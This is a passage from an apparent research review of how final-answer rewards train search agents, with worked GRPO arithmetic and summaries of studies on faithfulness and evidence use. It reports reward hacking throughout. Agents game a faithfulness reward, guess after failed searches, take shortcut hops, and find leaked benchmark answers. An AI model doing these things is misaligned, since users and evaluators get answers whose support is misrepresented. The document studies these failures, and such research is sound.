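Each model first took a closed-book test with four attempts per question, and a question counted as answered if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 answered the most questions, 44.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the fewest, 20.4%. The benchmarks also included a Chinese version of BrowseComp and two other sets of hard questions, and the average across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark tested was 38.9%.

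Allowing four attempts overstates how well a model answers from memory. If all the questions were equally hard, a model that was right on about 14% of single attempts would answer 44.5% of them correctly at least once in four. The real single-attempt rate is probably higher than 14%, because a model tends to get the same questions right each time. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Glasseek* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp closed-book, while open-weight models built on the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%.

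A search engine raised MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points to 73.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4 points to 69.8%. Their scores look nearly equal on a leaderboard, although far more of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's came from searching.

For their second test, Fan and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of the questions with its own library of labelled documents. They removed every document that supports a correct answer, leaving the irrelevant ones and the "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The agents could still search but could not find support for the right answer. The table gives the share of questions answered in at least one of four attempts.

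| Model | Closed-book | Searching, with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a search engine that couldn't help than with no search engine at all.

In the third test, Fan and colleagues traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. They called a query model-originated if that information came from the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it came from a search result. For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. They also measured how often models used the evidence after a search returned a supporting document, counting it as used if it appeared in the model's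 reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM-5.1.

Fan and colleagues call the pattern intrinsic knowledge dependence. They argue that agents guess from memory and use the web mainly to confirm the guess, so the agents perform much worse when they can't confirm it.

### Does a low score without evidence show dependence on memory?

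An agent that relied only on its memory would have scored about the same with the evidence removed as it did closed-book. The fall from 26.1% to 6.2% shows that what the search returned, or failed to return, had a large effect on the final answer.

Caution could also cause this fall. Suppose an agent half-remembers the right answer, searches for support, finds none, and declines to answer. The judge in these tests marks a missing answer wrong, so this agent scores zero, just like one that confidently gives a false answer. The prompts encourage this behavior, since the closed-book prompt told the models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default prompt for searching told them to avoid "unsupported speculation".

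Caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Kimi models had their own search prompt and fell as far as the others. Agents that ran out of steps were also told to give a final answer, which makes declining less likely. Fan and colleagues suspect that the hard negatives drew agents away from correct answers they already had. Counting wrong answers separately from missing ones would help to distinguish this from caution.

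If an agent dropped a correct memory because a misleading page persuaded it, it read badly, but many users would say it was right to drop a memory that nothing supported. Fan and colleagues disagree, writing that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when its search finds no support. That policy would raise the agent's score in their test, but only by adding correct answers with no evidence behind them. The 6.2% that remained are already answers of this kind. This small share is the study's most direct evidence that agents sometimes search and then answer from memory anyway.

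The query counts can also be interpreted more favorably. BrowseComp's clues are deliberately vague, so a person would also think of candidate answers and look them up, and a query based on a guess can still lead to a page that establishes the answer. The low rate of evidence use is harder to justify, although three rounds is a short window for a question with many clues, and an agent may return to a document later.

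The strongest support for Fan and colleagues' account comes from their new benchmark, LiveBrowseComp. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built it, and they left out events that had drawn wide attention. No model answered even 2% of the questions closed-book. With a search engine, the eleven models they tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp, and individual models lost between 14 and 36 points. People who used only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of those from LiveBrowseComp, so the new questions don't seem to be inherently harder. On BrowseComp, agents also finished a noticeable group of questions within a few turns, as one would expect if they already knew the answers. That group largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp.

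Other things could have contributed to the drop. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that recent and obscure pages may be harder to find through the one search service the agents used. The software around the model also matters, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 38.3% on LiveBrowseComp in their tests and 48.1% in those of Pang and colleagues. The questions will lose their value as tests of search when later models train on text about the same events.

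Agents that search the open web can also raise their scores by finding a benchmark's own questions and answers copied onto public sites. Pang and colleagues found this in 2.1% to 11.2% of trajectories from five open-weight agents on BrowseComp-style questions. When they blocked the pages concerned, overall accuracy fell by 0.1 to 5.1 points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, estimate that such leaks raise scores on medical benchmarks by up to 4%, assuming that questions with and without leaks are equally hard. For most agents, this distorts scores much less than memory does. An agent that searches only a fixed copy of Wikipedia, as Search-R1 does, is unlikely to encounter such leaks.

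### The case for using memory

Memory is also useful, and some researchers want agents to use it more, because searching takes time and computation. Even GRASP, which was designed to be economical, used about 12,700 tokens per HotpotQA question with Gemini 3 Flash, including those used to index the documents. Gemini could answer about four in ten of those questions without any documents.

Searching can also make answers worse. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Gemini scored 39.6% with no documents and 36.1% after a single search. When Li and colleagues ran the same comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, its score fell from 25.0% to 23.5%. One search seldom finds the evidence for both hops, and the passages it finds can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly.

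R1-Searcher++, also called Smart-Searcher, is a successor to R1-Searcher from the same group. Its training rewards the model for using what it already knows, on the view that a good agent can tell when it needs to search and that looking up a fact it reliably knows is wasted effort. The model was trained on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where even a small model can answer a fair number of questions from memory.

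The argument holds only for answers the model reliably knows. Of the models above, only GPT-5 answered at least half of HotpotQA's questions correctly from memory. In Jin and colleagues' example, the closed-book model wrongly named Beyoncé as the singer behind Curious, and its answer gave no sign of the mistake. Having the documents does not always help either. Jenkins and colleagues examined 50 of GRASP's wrong answers on MuSiQue and traced 23 of them to bad judgement by the agent when it already had enough evidence. One recurring cause was that the agent overrode the evidence with what it remembered.

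Rewarding an agent for using its memory therefore makes sense only if it can tell its reliable memories from its unreliable ones. A final-answer reward gives limited help with this, because a lucky guess receives the same reward as a firm memory. Over many questions, guesses will fail more often and receive less reward on average, so the model may still learn something about when to rely on its memory.

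### When memory makes a search faulty

Whether a search is faulty depends on the evidence it gathered, not on where the agent got the idea for the answer. The invented attempts below all end with the answer "pygmy chimpanzee" and earn a reward of 1.

| Attempt at the Lomako question | What the evidence establishes | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers that the reserve protects bonobos, finds a page that confirms it, then finds the former name | Both hops | Sound |
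| Remembers that the reserve protects bonobos and looks up only the former name | The second hop | Faulty, unless the judge accepts the first hop as known |
| Remembers the whole answer, finds only pages about other reserves, and answers anyway | Nothing | Faulty |
| Remembers the whole answer and doesn't search | Nothing | Faulty as a search, though the answer may be reliable |

In the first attempt, the agent used the web to confirm what it remembered, which is the behaviour Fan and colleagues criticise. The search itself was sound, because a person who reads the trajectory can check both steps, and the agent would have had a chance to notice if its memory had been wrong. But the attempt is little help in judging whether the agent could have found the bonobo without already knowing about it, which is a fair complaint about a benchmark. Researchers can automatically count the cases where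 an agent writes down its answer before finding any evidence, but the agent may only be confirming what it remembers, so an early answer is a warning sign and not proof of a fault.

The last attempt is the hardest to classify. Search-R1's prompt instructs the model to search only if it lacks some knowledge, so an agent that answers immediately from a firm memory is following its instructions. Whether that is acceptable depends on the agent's purpose. It is fine for a user who only wants the former name of the bonobo, but a user who needs a source to check gets an unsupported claim. A researcher hoping to train a two-step search has rewarded the model for an attempt that contains no search.

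A model can also stop checking its guess too early. Pang and colleagues describe strong models that guess a candidate satisfying some of a question's clues and then search only to verify it. If the model checks only the clues it used to make the guess, the pages it finds will support the candidate whether or not it is right. The search is sound once it has covered enough clues to rule out the other candidates.

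## How a final-answer reward credits a bad search

A model can reach the right answer through a shortcut, memory or a guess, and exact match gives each of these a reward of 1. The effect of that reward also depends on the model's other attempts at the same question, because GRPO scores each attempt against its group. The examples below use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, so they show which way training pushes a model but give little idea of how far.

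### Eight attempts at one question

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the question of what the IFFHS voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992.

| Attempts | What happens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Find that the father is Peter Schmeichel, then find his title | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Search for the 1992 IFFHS vote and copy the title without checking whose father he is | 1 | +0.58 |
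| 2 | Give a wrong title | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 6/8, or 0.75, and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ +0.58, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.75)/0.433 ≈ −1.73. The update favours the text of all six correct attempts equally, although three of them never established the answer. A reward that also depended on the evidence could separate the sound attempts from the shortcuts.

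With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on p, the share of the group that is right:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

A group of attempts that are all correct gives no signal, so a question that the model always answers correctly by a shortcut neither strengthens nor weakens the habit. Correct attempts get the largest positive signal on hard questions. When only one attempt in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If the model nearly always gets a question wrong, there is a fair chance that its one correct answer was lucky.

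Partial credit can even reinforce a wrong answer. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO gives a failed attempt a positive advantage whenever its reward is above the group's average, which often happens early in training or on difficult tasks. Suppose one attempt at the Lomako question answers "chimpanzee" and earns an F1 reward of 0.67, while the other seven earn 0. The partial answer then gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a fully correct answer would get, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward.

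In the Schmeichel group, the sound attempts and the shortcuts have equal advantages, so any preference between the two routes comes from the wrong answers. Suppose both wrong attempts tried to identify the father and failed. The five attempts on the intended route would then have an average advantage of (3 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73)/5 ≈ −0.35, compared with +0.58 for the shortcut. If both had been failed shortcuts, the averages would be reversed. Training favours whichever route succeeds more often.

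### Why a shorter route can win

Suppose an agent completes any single hop correctly 80% of the time, hops fail independently, and one failed hop spoils the answer. A sound two-hop search then succeeds 0.8² = 64% of the time and a sound four-hop search 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%, while a shortcut that needs only one hop succeeds 80% of the time. In a large group split evenly between the intended route and the shortcut, the average normalized advantage on a two-hop question is about −0.18 for the intended route and +0.18 for the shortcut. On a four-hop question, these become −0.40 and +0.40, so training favors the shortcut more strongly on the questions meant for training long searches.

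Some of these assumptions favour the shortcut. One failed hop need not lead to a wrong answer. *PiCA* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a step-by-step reward for search agents, points out that agents can correct themselves, which makes it hard to call any single step fatal. An agent that notices every failed hop and retries it once completes a hop 96% of the time and a two-hop search 92% of the time, four percentage points behind the shortcut. The shortcut's one hop may also be harder than a hop on the intended route, as in a search for "the former name of an animal".

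Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about real training data in *AgenticRAG-R1*. They write that most multi-hop questions need only one retrieval or shallow reasoning, so short attempts often earn more reward than long ones. They cite earlier work for this and use the claim to motivate their training method.

### When only some questions have a shortcut

A training set contains questions with and without a shortcut. Suppose the one-hop route still gives the right answer 10% of the time where it doesn't apply, because the agent happens to land on the right page. If a share s of the questions admits the shortcut and the model takes it every time, it succeeds on

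$$0.8s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.1 + 0.7s$$

of them. For two-hop questions, this exceeds the sound search's 0.64 when s is above 0.54/0.7, or about 77%. For four-hop questions, the break-even share is about 0.31/0.7, or 44%. These figures compare average rewards. GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, which moves the thresholds only to about 76% and 47% if the attempts are split evenly between the routes.

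About 30% of HotpotQA's questions can be answered in one step. At that share, an agent that always took the one-step shortcut would succeed 31% of the time, compared with 64% for one that always took both hops. An agent that can't tell which questions have a shortcut should therefore learn to take both hops, even if the true share is twice as high.

If the model can tell which questions allow the shortcut, there is no threshold. It can take one hop on those questions and two on the rest, and succeed 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.64 ≈ 69% of the time. This beats always taking two hops, even if few questions allow the shortcut, so the model learns the shortcut wherever it works.

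Real models probably fall somewhere in between, using cues that are right only some of the time. For example, a question that names an organisation and a year may be more likely to have a one-step answer. The 77% threshold then applies to the questions with that cue, and the rest of the dataset hardly matters. A dataset with few shortcuts can still train the habit if the wording of the questions hints at which ones have them.

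The habit does harm when a question contains the cue but needs the skipped hop, because the agent may then return a plausible answer about the wrong person.

### What a guess earns

A model that guesses on a yes/no or either/or question without searching gets the reward about 50% of the time. A sound two-hop search gets it 64% of the time, so a model that can search reasonably well gains nothing by guessing instead.

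A final-answer reward gives nothing for admitting that a search failed, so an agent does better by guessing. If each hop succeeds 80% of the time, an agent that guesses whenever a hop fails is right on 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 82% of two-hop yes/no questions and about 70% of four-hop ones. Lucky guesses make up 22% of its correct answers on the two-hop questions and 42% on the four-hop ones. The reward also credits the failed queries that preceded each lucky guess. If the search corpus lacks a page that the question needs, the agent can earn the reward only through memory or luck.

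Guesses at open-ended questions succeed less often, but the model gets many tries. If each guess is right with probability g, the chance that at least one of n guesses is right is 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for n = 5 (Search-R1's group size), n = 16, and n = 48 (16 attempts in each of three passes through the training data).

| Chance that one guess is right | 5 attempts | 16 attempts | 48 attempts |
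|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (yes/no or either/or) | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 25% (one of four options) | 76% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 81% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 15% | 38% |

Any of these lucky answers gets a positive advantage if another attempt in its group is wrong, which is likely when the model is guessing.

On a single training question, these pushes raise the probability of the particular answer, so the model can memorise it over several passes. Across many questions with balanced answers, the pushes towards "yes" and "no" roughly cancel. The model still learns to guess after a failed search, because guessing earns more reward than giving no answer.

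Other kinds of training have the same problem. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model whose GRPO training used only multiple-choice questions, and acknowledges that the model could learn to pick the right letter without mastering the clinical reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge whether a correct answer to a maths problem rests on flawed reasoning. Because the model could often guess the verdict, they also had it name the step where the error occurs, and penalised it more the further that step was from the actual error.

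### The error-amplification theorem

Shortcuts and lucky guesses are whole strategies, but an attempt that reaches the right answer can also contain a single bad step, such as a misread passage, that the agent later recovers from. Jiang, Fang and colleagues give a theorem about such steps for an attempt with T steps and a reward r_out that depends only on the final answer. Each step has a true contribution φ to the outcome, and the contributions add up to r_out. One step, a_e, is an error with a negative contribution, φ_e < 0.

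1. Since the reward belongs to the whole attempt, each step in effect receives an equal share, r_out/T.
2. The update for the faulty step is then

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \mu \, \frac{r_{\text{out}}}{T} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_e \mid s_e)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, μ is the learning rate, and π(a_e | s_e) is the probability that the model takes this step given everything before it.

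3. For a small learning rate, the new probability of the step is approximately

$$\pi_{k+1}(a_e) \approx \pi_k(a_e)\left(1 + \mu \, \frac{r_{\text{out}}}{T} \, \lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_e \mid s_e) \rVert^2\right)$$

The added term is positive whenever the final answer is right, so the faulty step becomes more likely even though it did harm.

4. The step's excess credit is ε_e = r_out/T − φ_e. Over K updates, the total bias grows in proportion to ε_e × K.

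For example, each step in a correct five-step attempt receives a share of 0.2. A step whose true contribution was −0.3 therefore receives 0.5 too much.

The equal split is the most important assumption. If the faulty step were credited with its true contribution instead, the sign in step 2 would change and the faulty step's probability would fall. The equal split is a fair description of GRPO. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) shows that with a single reward at the end, the update is the same whether the answer is treated as one action or each token as its own. The theorem's division by T only changes the scale.

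The split describes Proximal Policy Optimization, which produced Search-R1's main results, less well because its value network can in principle give some steps more credit than others. How well it does so in practice is in doubt, since *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) notes that recent methods get strong results without a value network.

Two further assumptions make the theorem look stronger than it is. According to a footnote, the theorem ignores GRPO's comparison with the group. Without that comparison, and with rewards that are never negative, a wrong attempt causes no update, so a faulty step can only gain credit. In the Schmeichel group, where the comparison applies, each wrong attempt pushes its steps down three times as hard as each right attempt pushes its steps up. The theorem also assumes that the excess credit stays constant over all K updates, as if the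 step kept appearing in right attempts no matter how the model changed.

The theorem correctly describes how one correct attempt affects a faulty step within it, but it doesn't show that such steps become more common over a whole training run. It also doesn't cover shortcuts, which contribute positively because they raise the chance of a right answer.

### When faulty steps average out

The main objection to the theorem is that a harmful step will also appear in wrong attempts, which reduce its credit. Haytham ElFadeel explains in an online note on reward models that if wrong attempts keep failing at the third step, that step's average advantage will eventually fall below that of the others. He adds that averaging solves the problem only partly and needs many attempts per question.

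Suppose four of the eight attempts in the Schmeichel group repeat a query for no reason. If three of those four are right and one is wrong, the pushes on the repeated query add up to 3 × 0.58 − 1.73 ≈ 0. If two are right and two are wrong, the total is about −2.3. The repeated query is reinforced only if attempts that contain it succeed more than 75% of the time, the group's overall rate. A useless but harmless search gets no net push on average, so training doesn't tend to remove it.

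*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) argues more generally that a single reward for the whole answer gives an unbiased estimate of the right update for each token. "Unbiased" means correct on average for the goal of earning more reward, so an unbiased update favours a shortcut if the shortcut earns more.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of the averaging argument for GRPO. Let α be the chance that an attempt with sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and c the share of attempts that are sound. In a large group with standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

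$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Training makes sound reasoning more common whenever α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues assume that this usually holds, because language models learn strong logical habits in earlier training. They acknowledge that a model's bias sometimes produces the right answer, and that training then reinforces the bias.

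The proof needs large groups. In small ones, a harmful detour often looks as good as or better than no detour. Suppose attempts with the detour succeed 60% of the time and attempts without it 80%, and a group of eight contains four of each. The detour attempts get more correct answers than the others in about 15% of such groups and the same number in another 25%. Averaging over thousands of questions can correct this when the detour is a general habit, such as repeating a query. It helps much less with an error about one particular fact, which may come up in only a handful of attempts.

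Longer attempts make the estimate of the update noisier. Jang shows that its variance can grow with the square of the number of tokens in the worst case, so doubling the length of attempts could require four times as many samples for the same precision. Search agents write several queries and thoughts before they answer, so they may need more samples than a model that answers directly.

More attempts don't help if α is smaller than β. With the reliabilities above, an attempt that starts on the intended two-hop route is right 64% of the time and a shortcut is right 80% of the time, which reverses the signs in the formula. Wen and colleagues sort attempts by their finished reasoning, and a sound search that finishes nearly always gives the right answer. But the model must choose its route before it knows how the search will end. A two-hop search that fails can start with the same good query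 as one that succeeds, so the average advantage of that query reflects both outcomes.

Averaging also requires the group to contain sound attempts. If a model already takes the shortcut 95% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight contain no attempt at the intended route. On a question where the shortcut doesn't work, all eight attempts in such a group may be wrong, which gives no signal. If one is right by luck, it gets +2.65, and the model becomes more likely to take the shortcut on that question.

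Experiments in mathematics give mixed evidence on how well averaging works. Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 maths questions and had a smaller model check the reasoning several times. Among right answers, the share with sound reasoning rose steadily but slowly during training. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easy questions right nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its answers still contained flawed reasoning.

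Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on what appears to be the same set of questions, and the flawed share of its right answers stayed at around 30% throughout. The two groups used different models and different judges, which could explain much of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues also found that many judge models are too strict and flag trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions, so neither group's figures are exact.

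In a preliminary trial, Ding and colleagues gave right answers with flawed reasoning the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but ended with clearly higher scores on a competition maths test. If the flaws had been averaging out, removing the reward for them should have made little difference. Averaging may work even less well for search agents, because "yes" or "no" is much easier to guess than the whole-number answers to Wen and colleagues' training questions.

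## What agents trained on final answers do when they search

The invented examples show how a final-answer reward can credit a bad search, but not how often trained agents search badly. To measure that, researchers would need to count the correct answers whose evidence didn't support them. Most studies of trained agents instead score correct and incorrect attempts together.

### Whether the reasoning follows from the search

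In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) examined Search-R1, ReSearch and Wang and colleagues' DeSA (from *Beyond Outcome Reward*). The agents write their thoughts, queries and answers in separately marked blocks. Zhou and colleagues call a block faithful if it follows from the block before it, and they measure faithfulness at three points.

| Measure | What it tests | How the researchers score it |
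|---|---|---|
| Think-search | Whether a query follows from the thought just before it | A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives 1 or 0. A second model tests whether the thought implies the query |
| Information-think | Whether the thought after a search uses what the search returned | The same judge gives 1 or 0. A smaller model, trained to copy such judgements, does the same |
| Think-answer | Whether the final answer follows from the last thought | A program checks whether the answer's text appears in that thought. A second model tests whether the thought implies the answer |

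The next table gives the results on Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA. The first two measures use the judge's scores, and think-answer uses the text check. Search-R1 and ReSearch are the versions built on a 7-billion-parameter base model.

| Agent | Dataset | Exact match | Information-think | Think-search | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | NQ | 0.480 | 0.685 | 0.935 | 0.808 |
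| Search-R1 | HotpotQA | 0.433 | 0.564 | 0.817 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | NQ | 0.488 | 0.241 | 0.906 | 0.032 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | HotpotQA | 0.436 | 0.236 | 0.827 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch | NQ | 0.396 | 0.707 | 0.869 | 0.877 |
| ReSearch | HotpotQA | 0.406 | 0.586 | 0.808 | 0.912 |
| DeSA, 7 billion parameters | NQ | 0.468 | 0.255 | 0.627 | 0.575 |
| DeSA, 7 billion parameters | HotpotQA | 0.424 | 0.160 | 0.256 | 0.485 |

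Search-R1 and ReSearch mostly search for the information their thoughts call for, but they are worse at using the results. On HotpotQA, more than 40% of their thoughts after a search did not properly use the retrieved text.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, Search-R1 has to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. Its first search returns a passage that names Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of the banker Walter Sachs. The agent writes that there is no information about her husband, repeats the query word for word, and then answers "partner", which was her son's position at Goldman Sachs.

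The Search-R1 variant that earns extra reward for correct formatting is as accurate as plain Search-R1 but scores far lower on two of the three measures. Zhou and colleagues read its trajectories and found that it often issues its next query without commenting on the search results. It also tends to search until it runs out of turns, when the program forces it to answer. Its low scores therefore partly reflect reasoning that it never wrote down. A language model can use a passage without writing about it, so a low information-think score doesn't prove that the evidence was missing or unread.

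A high score doesn't prove that a search was sound either. The judge only has to check whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved text, which is less than Zhou and colleagues' definition requires. Think-answer checks the answer only against the last thought, so Search-R1 would have passed when it stated Jed Hoyer's birth date, probably from memory, and drew its answer from that date.

### How far the scoring methods agree

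Zhou and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of scoring methods using kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. On Search-R1's HotpotQA attempts, the judge and the smaller model gave the same information-think verdict 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. The smaller model also agreed with a human reader, one of the paper's authors, on 91 of 100 examples.

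The other two measures did worse. For think-answer on the same attempts, the text check gave 0.774 and the implication model 0.461, with a kappa of 0.39. For the 3-billion-parameter version of DeSA on Natural Questions, the two methods agreed 46% of the time and kappa was slightly below zero. After reading examples, Zhou and colleagues concluded that the implication model often rejects short answers that do follow from the reasoning, so they kept the text check. They acknowledge that this check misses paraphrases. It also passes any answer that the thought merely mentions.

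For think-search, the two methods agreed on 95% of their verdicts about Search-R1 on Natural Questions, but kappa was only 0.06. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low kappa to imbalance, since both methods approve almost everything.

### How many of the unfaithful attempts were right?

Zhou and colleagues write that agents trained only on outcomes often reason unfaithfully even when they reach the correct answer. The paper's scores don't show how often this happens, because they also include attempts that ended in a wrong answer. On HotpotQA, Search-R1 ignored or misused the retrieved text in 43.6% of cases and got 56.7% of questions wrong, so in principle all the cases of ignored or misused text could have come from questions it got wrong.

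The 7-billion-parameter version of DeSA failed the information-think test in 84.0% of cases and answered 57.6% of questions wrong. Even if every thought in its wrong attempts failed, the remaining 26.4 points would have to come from correct attempts. Since DeSA answered 42.4% of questions correctly, at least 62% of the thoughts in its correct attempts failed the test. The same calculation gives at least 46% for Search-R1 with the format reward. Both minimums assume that each attempt counts equally in the average, and they are too high if wrong attempts contain more searches than correct ones.

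### Using the measures as rewards

VERITAS is Zhou and colleagues' training method, which adds two of the three measures to Search-R1's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{info-think}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{think-answer}}$$

where R_EM is the exact-match reward. They left out think-search because the agents already scored well on it. The smaller model gives the information-think scores during training, since using Claude for every attempt would cost too much.

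The version with only the information-think reward added did best overall.

| | Search-R1 | With the information-think reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, average of seven datasets | 0.431 | 0.447 |
| Information-think, average of seven datasets | 0.608 | 0.697 |
| Information-think, Natural Questions | 0.762 | 0.933 |
| Information-think, HotpotQA | 0.614 | 0.718 |
| Information-think, MuSiQue | 0.442 | 0.490 |
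| Information-think, 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.349 | 0.354 |

Accuracy rose by 1.6 points, and three further runs gave similar results (0.442 to 0.446). Faithfulness improved most on Natural Questions, whose questions mostly need one search, and hardly at all on 2WikiMultihopQA. Search-R1's HotpotQA score is 0.614 in this table but 0.564 from the Claude judge, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

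The model that scored faithfulness after training also assigned the reward during training, so some of the gain may come from the agent learning to produce output that this model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this when they varied the timing of the reward. In the version above, they trained on exact match alone for one pass through the data and then phased in the faithfulness reward. When they applied it from the start, the average information-think score rose further, to 0.766, but accuracy was only 0.433, so almost all of the accuracy gain disappeared. They describe this as the agent gaming the faithfulness reward.

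### Skipped, repeated and invalid searches

Wang and colleagues looked for simpler faults that a program can find without judging any reasoning. They trained agents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with an exact-match reward and tested them on seven datasets. They counted an attempt as deficient if the agent never searched, repeated a query, or produced an invalid search, such as one with broken formatting or only punctuation.

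| Agent | Attempts | Retrieved text contains the answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Not deficient | 64.5% | 52.0% |
| 3 billion parameters | Deficient | 43.2% | 19.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | Not deficient | 67.9% | 56.9% |
| 7 billion parameters | Deficient | 37.4% | 17.4% |

For the 3-billion-parameter agent, 23.4% of attempts were deficient, and 19.8% of those still gave the right answer. These correct answers that followed a visible fault made up 4.6% of all attempts and about a tenth of all correct answers. For the larger agent, the published figures imply that about 11% of attempts were deficient and that these produced about 4% of the correct answers. The estimates are rough because the smaller agent's two accuracy figures imply an overall accuracy of about 44%, while Wang and colleagues report 36.0% elsewhere.

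The tenth isn't an estimate of all faulty searches. An agent that repeats a query may still have found good evidence. An agent can also copy Peter Schmeichel's title without checking whose father he is, and its search will have no visible fault. Wang and colleagues also point out that an attempt without these faults is well formed but may still search poorly. Two thirds of the smaller agent's attempts that failed to retrieve the answer had none of the three faults, as did four fifths of the larger agent's.

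Wang and colleagues conclude that these faults lower accuracy. But some of the association probably arises because an agent that finds nothing on a hard question is more likely to repeat itself.

### Training the search first

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called DeSA (Decoupling Search-and-Answering), which trains the agent in two stages. In the first stage, the agent earns a reward of 1 if the text it retrieved contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of its final answer. In the second stage, the reward depends only on the final answer. The table shows how the 3-billion-parameter agent changed.

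| | Exact-match reward throughout | DeSA after stage 1 | DeSA after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient attempts | 23.4% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Retrieved text contains the answer | 59.5% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Exact match | 36.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% |

In an unweighted average over the seven datasets, DeSA scored 0.363 with the smaller model and 0.418 with the larger one, compared with 0.336 and 0.396 for Search-R1. Both methods used the same starting models and the same algorithm, GRPO. Zhou and colleagues also list a version of Search-R1 that beats DeSA with an average of 0.431, but it was built on a different starting model and trained with Proximal Policy Optimization.

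The order of training seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues combined the two rewards in a single stage, the smaller model reached only 0.350. They also tried subtracting 0.2 from the stage-1 reward for attempts with a repeated or invalid query. This cut deficient attempts to 5.1% after that stage, but final accuracy was lower, at 0.347. An agent can avoid such a penalty by searching cautiously, which doesn't help it find more.

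Under the stage-1 reward, accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps while the share of searches that retrieved the answer kept rising, so Wang and colleagues had to switch to the second stage before that point. Agents can also earn the reward through shortcuts. On the Lomako question, an agent that retrieves the bonobo's page earns the full stage-1 reward because the page contains the words "pygmy chimpanzee", even if the agent never learned what the reserve protects. Short answers such as "yes" can appear in a passage by chance.

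DeSA's searches are therefore better by Wang and colleagues' measures, yet Zhou and colleagues gave it some of the lowest faithfulness scores of any agent they tested. Both results can hold because DeSA's first stage rewards retrieving a page that contains the answer, while neither stage rewards explaining how the page leads to the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that low think-search scores usually came from a missing thought before the query rather than a false one, so DeSA may have learned to search more and write less. Although they group DeSA with agents trained only on outcomes, its low scores are weak evidence about the effect of the final-answer reward on its own.

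### Errors inside successful research runs

Two audits from 2026 examine agents that do longer research on the open web. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two agent programs on 465 tasks, producing 2,790 trajectories. They divided each trajectory into spans, which are stretches of work with a single purpose, such as checking a source. Two language models proposed possible errors, and two human experts then checked each trajectory.

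A span counts as an error if it introduces, relies on or finalises a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affects the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent later corrected don't count as errors on their own.

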